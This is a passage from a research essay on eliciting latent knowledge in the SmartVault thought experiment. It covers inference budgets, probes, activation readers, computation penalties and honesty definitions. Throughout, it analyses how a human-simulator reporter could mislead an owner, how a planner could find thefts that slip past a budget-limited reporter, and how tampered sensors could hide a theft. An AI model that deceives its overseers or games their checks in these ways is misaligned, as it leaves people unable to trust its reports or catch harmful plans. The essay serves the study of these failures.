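The selection argument shows that if the owner uses the reporter as a filter, something has to run the inferences the predictor never ran. It does not show that the predictor knew about the five thefts or that the reporter was dishonest. Coverage is therefore better understood as a requirement on the vault's safety system than as part of honesty.

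### When the planner knows more than the predictor

A brute-force planner has no knowledge to elicit, but Christiano and colleagues note that a more capable planner would use learned models to guide its search, and that in practice we would also care about ELK for those models. A trained planner may have included the clamp and the van in the plan to get the diamond out of the building. The predictor receives only the resulting actions. Working out their purpose can be much harder than choosing them, just as finding the source of a paragraph is harder than copying it from an obscure book.

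The predictor could then hold p1 to p4 without combining them, while the planner already represents the theft. The system as a whole would have computed the theft, but the owner would have questioned the wrong part of it. A reporter that also reads the planner's activations might find the conclusion without deriving it.

Under some plans, an efficient predictor stops tracking the diamond altogether. Suppose a plan permanently replaces every sensor signal with fake readings of an undisturbed vault. The real diamond's location no longer affects any forecast, so the predictor could reuse its variable for the diamond to track the fake one. A direct translator that reads this variable would then report that the diamond is safe. The predictor must still represent the change to the sensors, because that change is what makes the real diamond irrelevant to its forecasts. The owner can therefore discover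 the problem, but only if they think to ask whether the sensors show what is really there.

Coverage would not help with every such plan. If the plan switches on a second AI system much more capable than the predictor, the predictor may predict only that the camera will keep showing a diamond. A beginner who plays a chess champion can likewise predict the result but not the moves. Deduction from what the predictor represents will not show whether the new system steals the diamond. The reporter's most useful answer would be that the plan creates something able to tamper with the vault.

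### Whatever one could reasonably ascribe

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano had earlier proposed a demanding standard for a question-answering system, A, that oversees another computation, C. We find out what A believes by asking it, but we consider every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. For example, if a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, we might say the program knows that 113,327 is prime.

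The overseer is "ascription universal" if its beliefs dominate every set of beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to C, whatever computation C is. To define domination, let 𝔼 stand for our own expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for the overseer's and 𝔼ᶜ for those we ascribe to C. For any bounded quantity X, and any suitably simple information Φ about 𝔼ᴬ and 𝔼ᶜ, domination requires

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ].

In other words, whatever we learn about the two sets of beliefs, our best estimate of X is what we expect the overseer's estimate to be. If we learn that the overseer gives the theft a probability of 0.9 and that C gives it 0.1, our estimate should also be 0.9. This standard describes when we would trust the overseer, who could meet it and still be wrong.

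An ascription is reasonable, roughly, if it does not require hard inference of its own. Christiano calls this the least formal part of the definition. If C makes a short series of deductions, we can ascribe to it the statements it produces, so the overseer of the computed predictor must know about the theft. Christiano also assumes that some reasonable procedure ascribes beliefs about two people, Alice and Bob, to an atom-by-atom simulation of the room they are in. By the same reasoning, the atoms-only predictor believes there is a diamond on the van. If finding people among atoms does not count as hard inference, it is difficult to see why three trivial deductions should, so the overseer would have to know about the theft even when the predictor has not made those deductions.

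McCarthy's rule gave the opposite result for the unchained predictor because it counts something as a belief only if every reasonably good ascription includes it, whereas Christiano's overseer has to match a belief if even one reasonable ascription includes it. McCarthy's rule avoids crediting a machine with more than it has, while Christiano's is meant to ensure that the overseer misses nothing. Christiano's rule also has a limit of sorts, since a procedure that had to break a cipher to find a belief would be doing the hard work itself, rather than the predictor.

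Christiano wants the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than the system it oversees. One of his targets is an overseer with a budget of kn that dominates a similar system with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. But Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues that one agent can have trouble overseeing another that is maximising a reward the overseer controls, even if the overseer is smarter.

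The selection argument also applies to universal overseers. Even if we don't expect any particular computation to trick the overseer, a search over many computations may find one that does. Christiano's answer is to apply the standard to the whole process, including the search. *Nuances with ascription universality* gives a related reason to look beyond the finished system. A lookup table does no planning, but it can be unsafe because of the process that filled in its entries, so we should also consider the beliefs of whatever helped to create it.

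In the SmartVault, the overseer would then have to match everything one could ascribe to the planner and the predictor over all the plans they considered. If the planner is a trained network that meant to steal the diamond, this would expose that intention. If the planner only tries every sequence, there is no intention to find, but the overseer may use computation in proportion to the whole search, which lets it run inferences that neither the planner nor the predictor ran.

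### Coverage up to a budget

An owner could require the reporter to state whatever anyone could derive from the predictor's information, given the question, within a fixed budget. This would avoid requiring either every consequence or none. The reporter would have to state the three-step theft if the budget is at least three steps, but would not have to break the cipher.

The ELK problem statement suggests a size for this budget. It requires the modified model to run in a similar time to the benchmark, so the reporter can use roughly as much computation for its answer as the predictor used for its forecasts. That would normally be more than enough for three easy steps.

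Suppose that of the five thefts that passed, three take 3 steps to infer, one takes 5 and one takes 40. With 50 honest plans as before, the results are:

| Budget in steps | Thefts that pass | All plans that pass | Share that are thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 55 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 52 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 51 | 2.0% |
| 40 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

But how much computation a forecast takes doesn't tell us how hard a theft is to infer. A predictor may be fast because it ignores everything it doesn't need for predicting sensor readings, and a reporter given a matching budget would then have little time to work out what the predictor skipped. It also matters who sets the budget. A developer who pays for the computation has a reason to keep it small, while the owner bears the loss if the reporter stops too soon. If the diamond is worth £1 million, raising the budget from 3 steps to 5 lowers the chance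 of a theft from 2 in 52 to 1 in 51, which saves the owner about £19,000 per plan on average. The owner would not know these figures in advance, but they show why whoever bears the loss should have a say in setting the budget.

It may also be practical to use more computation than the matched budget allows. If the planner ran the predictor on a million plans, using the equivalent of a thousand more runs on the winning plan would add only 0.1 per cent to the total computation.

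With any fixed budget, the reporter can miss harmful plans whose consequences take slightly more steps to work out. A planner can find these plans without knowing the budget. If the budget is 40 steps and the planner tries plans that take 39, 40 and 41 steps to work out, the reporter vetoes the first two and lets the third pass. Keeping the budget secret might stop an outside thief who gets only one attempt, but not a planner that can test every plan against the reporter.

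How serious this is depends on how much work an extra step takes for the thief and for the reporter. A thief could move the diamond from one crate to another before loading it, and each move would add one easy step to the inference. The reporter can handle this if the computation it is allowed grows with the number of events in the plan. That isn't enough for tricks that are easy to add but take far more computation to see through. If ten handovers could each go one of two ways, and the reporter has to consider every combination, there are 1,024 cases, and ten more handovers raise that to about a million. Encryption makes the difference in work even larger.

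A better defence is to change what counts as passing. So far, a plan has passed if the reporter finds no theft within the budget. The owner could instead require the reporter to derive, within the budget, that the owner will still have the diamond at the end. The reporter would then answer "not established" for a plan whose outcome takes slightly more computation to derive than the budget allows, and the owner would veto it.

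This would also rule out some honest plans. If 20 of the 50 are too complicated for the reporter to confirm in time, only 30 remain. No thefts remain as long as every derivation of safety is correct. The owner can easily accept the loss of those 20 plans if simple plans protect the diamond well enough, but the best defences may be too complicated for both the reporter and the owner.

The change also alters which mistakes the planner's search can exploit. A theft can no longer go unreported for lack of an inference, but it can if the reporter wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe. A planner that tries enough plans may find a case where this happens. The owner then depends on the reporter's reasoning as well as on the predictor's knowledge.

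## Does a reporter that reasons for itself still report the predictor's knowledge?

When the owner relies on the reporter's reasoning as well as the predictor's knowledge, a correct answer about the theft may come entirely from the predictor's knowledge or not from it at all. The difference matters even while the answers are right, because the predictor can forecast plans that are too complicated for people to follow. A reporter that draws on the predictor has some chance of staying right about those plans, but one that works everything out for itself will go wrong once the plans exceed its own ability. The owner can't see this coming during training, which uses only plans that people understand.

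### Four ways to be right about the theft

Suppose someone has stolen the diamond and the reporter says so. It could have reached that answer in at least four ways:

- **Reading.** The predictor took the three steps, and the reporter finds the conclusion in the activations and puts it into words.
- **Chaining.** The predictor represents p1 to p4 and the linking rules but never combines them. The reporter takes the three steps.
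- **Adding facts.** The predictor represents p1, p3 and p4 but nothing about the clamp. The reporter has learned elsewhere that clamps of this make lock whenever the insert moves, so it supplies p2 itself and then infers the theft.
- **Working from the input.** The reporter ignores the activations, reads the action sequence and works out for itself where the diamond goes.

Suppose we test one reporter of each of the four kinds on 1,000 plans, and all four get the same 950 right. More plans of the same sort won't tell them apart, so an experimenter has to change something and see whether each reporter's answer changes. The table shows what should happen if the experimenter makes one change at a time after the predictor has finished, so that editing its activations sets off no further computation in the predictor.

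| How the reporter gets its answer | Edit the pattern for the theft | Edit p1 | Change the reporter's belief about clamps | Change the action sequence the reporter sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Chaining | No such pattern | Changes | Same | Same |
| Adding facts | No such pattern | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Working from the input | Same | Same | May change | Changes |

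A real reporter might mix these methods, or use different ones for different plans. It might also depend on the activations without using the information they carry. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that considers all the situations a person would think consistent with the video, and uses the predictor's activations as a random seed to choose among them. Editing p1 may well change this reporter's answer, but the change would be unrelated to what the edit means. The experimenter therefore has to check the direction of the change. Replacing "the insert goes to the bay" with "the insert stays in the vault" should turn a yes into a no, and editing the colour of the cart should leave the answer unchanged.

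Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that would make even this test unreliable. It has memorised what its own predictor looks like, acts as a human simulator while everything matches, and gives nonsense answers if anything differs. They devised it as a counterexample to the proposal to reward reporters that stop working when attached to a different predictor. It would also react to every edit in the table without having read any facts about the diamond.

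### Simulating a person is reasoning too

Letting a reporter reason allows an honest one to state a theft that the predictor never inferred, but this may not favour it over the human simulator. The human simulator already reasons, and working out what a person would believe may take more inference than the three steps to the theft.

The direct translator can also reason as a person would, if it first uses p1 to p4 to set the variables in the owner's Bayes net. The two reporters might then run the same inference procedure on different inputs. The direct translator would start from the facts in the activations, and the other reporter from a picture of something like a diamond. A rule about how much a reporter may infer does not address this difference.

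Forbidding inference altogether does not help either. Christiano and colleagues point out that a realistic predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor also forecasts the owner's phone calls, and so represents that the owner will think the diamond is safe. A reporter could read off this conclusion without doing any reasoning and give the deceived owner's answer. Reading off a computed conclusion is therefore honest only if the conclusion is about the diamond and not about what somebody will believe.

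Another approach is to look for signs of the wrong kind of reasoning across many plans. In Christiano and colleagues' example, an innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing one place in the computer's memory, is a step towards hacking the camera. When a plan includes this action, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to a successful defence of the diamond, and treats the two as independent. So the diamond looks safe in about half of these plans.

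A person who doesn't know what the action does thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations for a diamond that looks safe. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25 per cent of the plans and a successful defence in another 25 per cent, and almost never reports both. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of plans. A training method could treat this negative correlation as suspicious and penalise it.

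However, the reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappears. It would have to find where people's expectations are wrong, which might take many runs of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues fear that a model of intermediate size, which needs much less compute than the predictor, would be enough to find these errors.

### What a probe finds and what it works out

Researchers who study language models had a similar dispute over probes. A probe that can tell nouns from verbs may have found a distinction the network makes, or it may have learned some grammar itself.

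In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking this with a control task. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Probes with a hidden layer did well on both tasks and so had low selectivity, while linear probes were more selective.

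We can design a control task for the theft by randomly labelling each of the 16 combinations of true and false for p1 to p4 as yes or no. There are 65,536 possible labellings, and a probe that can learn any of them can combine the facts itself. If the activations encode each fact as 1 or 0, a linear probe can learn only 1,882 of the labellings, about 3 per cent, so it will usually fail on a random one and count as selective. But the earlier rule p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 > 3.5 gives one of those 1,882, so the linear probe can still infer the theft itself. A control task can therefore identify a probe that can learn almost any labelling, but it can't rule out that a more limited probe infers the label we care about.

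Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to the whole approach in 2020. A network computes its activations from its input, so the activations can't contain any information that the input lacks. In symbols,

I(theft; activations) ≤ I(theft; input),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal if different inputs always produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a weak one only underestimates the information present.

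The inequality describes an ideal observer who already knows how action sequences and thefts are related. Such an observer could learn nothing from the predictor that it could not get from the action sequence and the video so far. A reporter does not start with this knowledge, so it can learn from the predictor, which learned during training how carts, clamps and vans behave. Mutual information also doesn't measure how much computation is needed to extract the information. An encrypted message and its key together contain as much information about a theft as the decrypted text does.

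Yilun Xu and colleagues, also in 2020, defined a kind of information that depends on what the observer can compute. Let V be the set of rules the observer is able to use, where a rule f takes evidence x and gives each possible answer a probability. Write f(x)(y) for the probability it gives to the true answer y. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(x)(y) that any rule in V achieves,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

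where H_V(Y) is the same average for the best rule that sees no evidence. I_V is the usable information that X gives about Y. If V contains every possible rule, it equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

Suppose half of all plans are thefts, so that an observer who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a plan is a theft. If V contains only rules that read one pattern, the computed predictor's activations provide the whole bit and the unchained predictor's provide less. If V also contains rules that take three steps, both predictors' activations provide the whole bit. This measure draws the same distinction as a budget of reasoning, but expresses it in bits. It also has the same limitation, because it measures what a particular kind of reader can get from the activations and does not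 show that the predictor could have reached the same conclusion.

### Language models that read activations

More recent readers answer questions in sentences. LatentQA trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. "Activation Oracles" (Karvonen et al., 2025) extends the idea to activations of many kinds. These systems are the closest so far to the reporter in the SmartVault. But unlike a linear probe, such a reader can use its own knowledge and reasoning as a language model to answer each question, so it could be using any of the four methods.

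Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested what readers of this kind add to the text itself. The questions covered six types of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. One reader, trained on LatentQA, received the activations of a Llama 3 model that had processed a short text. For comparison, an ordinary copy of Llama 3 received the text and the question but no activations. Both answered 64 per cent of questions correctly on average. With a Ministral model, the copy that saw only the text scored 68 per cent and the reader 61 per cent.

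They also tested Patchscopes, which needs no extra training and works much like the method Biran and colleagues used to find John Lennon. It scored 38 per cent with Llama 3 and 27 per cent with Ministral, although an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of several outputs.

The averages hide some differences between topics. With Llama 3, the trained reader did better than the comparison model on athletes' sports (84 per cent to 76) and worse on which country a dish comes from (45 to 58). A tie does not show that the reader did not use the activations. Both models started from the same weights, so they had much the same knowledge, and we cannot tell from questions that both can answer where either got its answer.

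Li and colleagues then showed that a reader could answer many of the questions without using anything the first model had worked out. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct an input text from the activations it produced. An ordinary Llama 3 that read only the reconstructed texts got 82 per cent of the currencies and 76 per cent of the sports right. The LatentQA reader got 79 per cent of the currencies and 84 per cent of the sports.

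So in the SmartVault example, hiding the action sequence from the reporter may not stop it from working from the input, because it could recover the sequence from the activations and then reason about it from scratch. Editing the activations would then affect the reporter only where they encode the actions.

A better test uses two models that know different things. If the first model has learned which country a person named Alice comes from and the reader has not, the reader can answer reliably only by getting the country from the first model's activations. In such tests, Li and colleagues found that the answers often reflected what the reader knew. When the reader knew something that the first model didn't, it tended to answer from its own knowledge. Similarly, if a reporter added its own facts about clamps, the owner would think they came from the predictor.

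More encouragingly, Karvonen and colleagues reported that their oracles could recover facts that a model had learned in further training but that its input did not mention. The two findings are compatible, since a reader may be able to read what a model knows but still not do so when it has its own answer.

Some researchers have also found that models explain their own activations better than other models can, and concluded that models have privileged access to their own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes the advantage to architecture, because a model already uses its own internal representations, while a different model first has to learn to translate them. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a reader built from Ministral scored no more than 20 per cent on any type of fact when it read Llama 3's activations. An ELK reporter shares the predictor's computation,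 so it would have the same advantage. This would make the predictor's knowledge easier to read, but the reporter could still work out answers for itself instead of reading them.

### Ninety per cent from the activations, 88 from the input

Suppose we train one reporter on the predictor's activations and another of the same design on the predictor's input. Both judge the same 1,000 new plans, half of which are thefts. With equal computation, the activation reporter gets 900 right and the input reporter gets 880.

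If each reporter gives its answers a probability that matches its accuracy, the activations provide 0.53 bits of usable information per question and the input provides 0.47. The likelihood of getting this gap by chance depends on how much the two reporters' mistakes overlap. If there are 30 plans that only the activation reporter gets right and 10 that only the input reporter gets right, chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in a hundred. If the numbers are 120 and 100, the gap is still 20 plans, but chance would produce one at least that large about one time in five.

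Even if the gap is real, we can't conclude that the predictor contributed 2 per cent of the answers and the reporter's own reasoning contributed the rest. The input reporter's result shows only that a reporter can get 880 answers without the predictor. The activation reporter may have read all 900 of its answers from the activations, or it may have read none of them and gained its 20 extra plans because p1 to p4 were already worked out, which left it more time to chain them.

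"Equal computation" is also ambiguous. Suppose a forecast takes the predictor 100 units of computation and the activation reporter then uses 7. If the input reporter also gets 7 units, it can do little to work out what the plan does and might score 60 per cent. The 30-point gap between it and the activation reporter would show that the predictor's work saves the reporter a lot of computation. If the input reporter gets all 107 units and scores 88 per cent, the remaining gap suggests that the predictor learned something in training that the input reporter did not. With 200 units, the input reporter might catch up. For ELK, the comparison at 107 units is more demanding, but I would want to see both.

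A small average gap can also hide a large gap on intricate plans. Perhaps 800 of the plans are simple and both reporters get 98 per cent of them right, while on the 200 intricate plans the activation reporter gets 58 per cent right and the input reporter 48 per cent. These figures give the same totals of 900 and 880. A planner that searches for plans that look good will find many intricate ones, so the owner should care more about the 10-point gap on those plans than the 2-point average gap.

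These figures don't show which method produced the 900 answers, but the edits described earlier might. If editing a premise or the pattern for the theft reverses 850 of the 900 answers in the right direction, the reporter is using the predictor for nearly all of them, even though it does barely better than the input alone.

### What a penalty on computation favours

The similar-time condition in the ELK problem statement excludes a reporter that takes a thousand times as long as the predictor. But if "similar" allows double the time, a reporter could repeat the whole forecast from the input.

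Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising computation during training. The reporter's loss becomes

loss on its answers + λ × computation used,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the predictor has already done the difficult inference, so the cheapest way to answer well is to reuse its results. The saving may even grow with the size of the predictor.

Suppose the penalty counts one unit for each item read and one for each chaining step, and each unit adds λ = 0.01 to the loss. A wrong answer adds 1. Reading a finished conclusion about the theft then adds 0.01, while chaining from four premises in three steps adds 0.07. Making the forecast again adds at least as much to the loss as a wrong answer, so in this case the penalty discourages it, as its designers intended.

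But it can also stop the reporter before the third step. A reporter that has worked out that the diamond is on the van has used 5 units. It needs 2 more, one to read who is driving and one to combine this with the diamond being on the van. If it stops and answers that nobody has stolen the diamond, it saves 0.02. Stopping is the better strategy whenever fewer than 1 in 50 of the training plans that put the diamond on a van are thefts, which is quite likely if the owner regularly sends the diamond out. Training then selects a reporter that doesn't make the final inference, even though every premise for it was available.

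A weaker penalty makes this less likely. With λ at 0.0001, stopping is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 5,000 such plans are thefts. Even this small penalty is lower for chaining than for repeating the forecast, so chaining is the better option if both give equally good answers.

The human simulator also avoids repeating the forecast, because it reads the finished video and works out what a person would make of it. If that takes 6 units on the training plans, the simulator beats chaining, which takes 7, for every positive λ. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this counterexample with the Game of Life, and it applies when inference in the human's model is fairly easy on the training plans. They think well-chosen training questions might reverse the comparison, if the questions were so hard that only a reporter that reused the predictor's work could answer them with little computation.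 But a question could also be too hard for both the person and the predictor. For example, a person can't decrypt a message without the key, and perhaps the predictor can't either.

They also consider penalizing the reporter for the computation the predictor did to produce the activations the reporter uses. The predicted video comes at the end of the predictor's computation, so a human simulator is penalized for all of it. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter would use only the earliest activations and recompute everything else, which is nearly the same as working from the input.

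In our case, this penalty would lead training to favour a reporter that reasons for itself even though the predictor had already drawn the conclusion. The 12-layer network has p1 to p4 ready by layer 4 and infers the theft at layer 11. If the penalty is 10 units per layer, a reporter that reads the finished conclusion incurs 110 units for 11 layers and 1 for the reading, or 111 in total. A reporter that takes p1 to p4 from layer 4 and chains them itself incurs 40 units for the layers and 7 for its own work, or 47 in total. The second reporter's answer would be just as true, but an owner who wanted to know what the predictor had concluded would get the reporter's own conclusion instead.

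The penalty also has a worse problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is hacked, it is settled what people will believe, but not yet whether the robber will steal the diamond. A reporter that stops as early as possible can answer "safe" at that point.

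### Honest according to whose model?

Friedl and colleagues define honesty as giving the most probable answer according to the agent's own model, without specifying where the answer comes from. In one of their examples, a football referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. If he disregards their correct report and rules a good goal offside, he is mistaken but honest.

To apply this to a reporter that reasons, we have to decide whether the agent is the predictor alone or the predictor and reporter combined. Suppose the predictor is certain of p1, p3 and p4 but gives only a 0.4 probability to the clamp holding the diamond, and suppose the diamond is safe if the clamp doesn't hold it. The reporter knows this make of clamp and puts the probability at 0.99. Theft then has a probability of 0.4 under the predictor's model, so the honest answer is no. Under a model that includes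 the reporter's knowledge, the probability is 0.99, so "yes" is honest for the combined system but dishonest as a report of the predictor's beliefs.

Friedl and colleagues avoid this conflict by treating the question-answering system as one agent with one model. This is reasonable for a single language model that answers questions itself, but less so when the reporter is an addition with its own training and perhaps its own facts, as Li and colleagues' readers were.

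The example also shows a drawback of asking for a best guess. An owner who hears "no" from a system that gives the theft a 0.4 probability will keep the plan, and may lose the diamond. The owner needs that probability to decide whether to veto the plan. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one could ask for the agent's degree of belief instead, and say that the definition of honesty would then have to change.

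They also prove that for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to identify the right answer, honest answers and true answers are the same in suitable environments. This is reassuring if the owner only wants to know about the diamond. But under these conditions the owner can't tell from the answers whose knowledge they express, since a perfect reader, a perfect chainer and a perfect independent investigator would all give the same ones. A penalty on computation favours some equally capable agents over others, so their impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it, but the counterexamples still do.

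### Automated science or automated interpretability

There is an argument that ELK, pursued far enough, becomes one of two other projects: automating science or interpreting the predictor. A reporter that states what will really happen to the diamond needs a way to find out when the predictor is wrong. Building one amounts to automating science, and whenever it overrules the predictor, its answer no longer informs us about the predictor. If we instead want to know what the predictor takes to be true, the task is interpretation. We should then train the reporter on the work of experts in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. The training should start with small parts of the predictor and work up to its conclusions about the vault.

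On this argument, interpretation is the less demanding project and perhaps the more useful one. To find out whether an AI system is trying to betray us, we need to know what it believes, whether or not it is right. This seems convincing for a trained planner that intends to steal the diamond, but less so for a brute-force planner, which has no intentions. If the predictor wrongly represents the clamp as open, a perfect interpreter will report that the diamond is safe, and the owner will approve a plan that loses it.

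A reporter trained on experts' work can still learn to copy their judgement, including their systematic mistakes, without examining the network. The experts would also have to understand the relevant parts of a large network well enough to label them, which they often can't do at present.

The choice between interpretation and science leaves out chaining. A reporter that combines p1 to p4 goes beyond interpretation because it reaches a conclusion the predictor didn't, but it isn't doing science because it gathers no new evidence about the vault. In the theft case, chaining gives the owner what they need in three easy steps.

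The argument also assumes that the reporter gives a single answer. It could instead state where each part came from:

- Read from the predictor: the cart takes the insert to the bay, loaders put everything there onto a van, and the driver is unauthorised.
- Added by the reporter: this make of clamp locks when the insert moves.
- Inferred by the reporter: the diamond is on the van, and someone has stolen it.

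The owner could then edit the activations to test the facts listed as read from them, and use a manufacturer's manual to confirm the fact about clamps, while anyone can follow the inference. If the reporter missed a theft, the same list would help show whether the predictor lacked a premise or the reporter failed to take a step.

A human simulator could also produce such a list, with "the diamond is on the pedestal" as something it had read from the predictor. An experimenter could test for this by editing the predictor's representation of the object on the pedestal, without changing the predicted video, and checking whether that entry changes.
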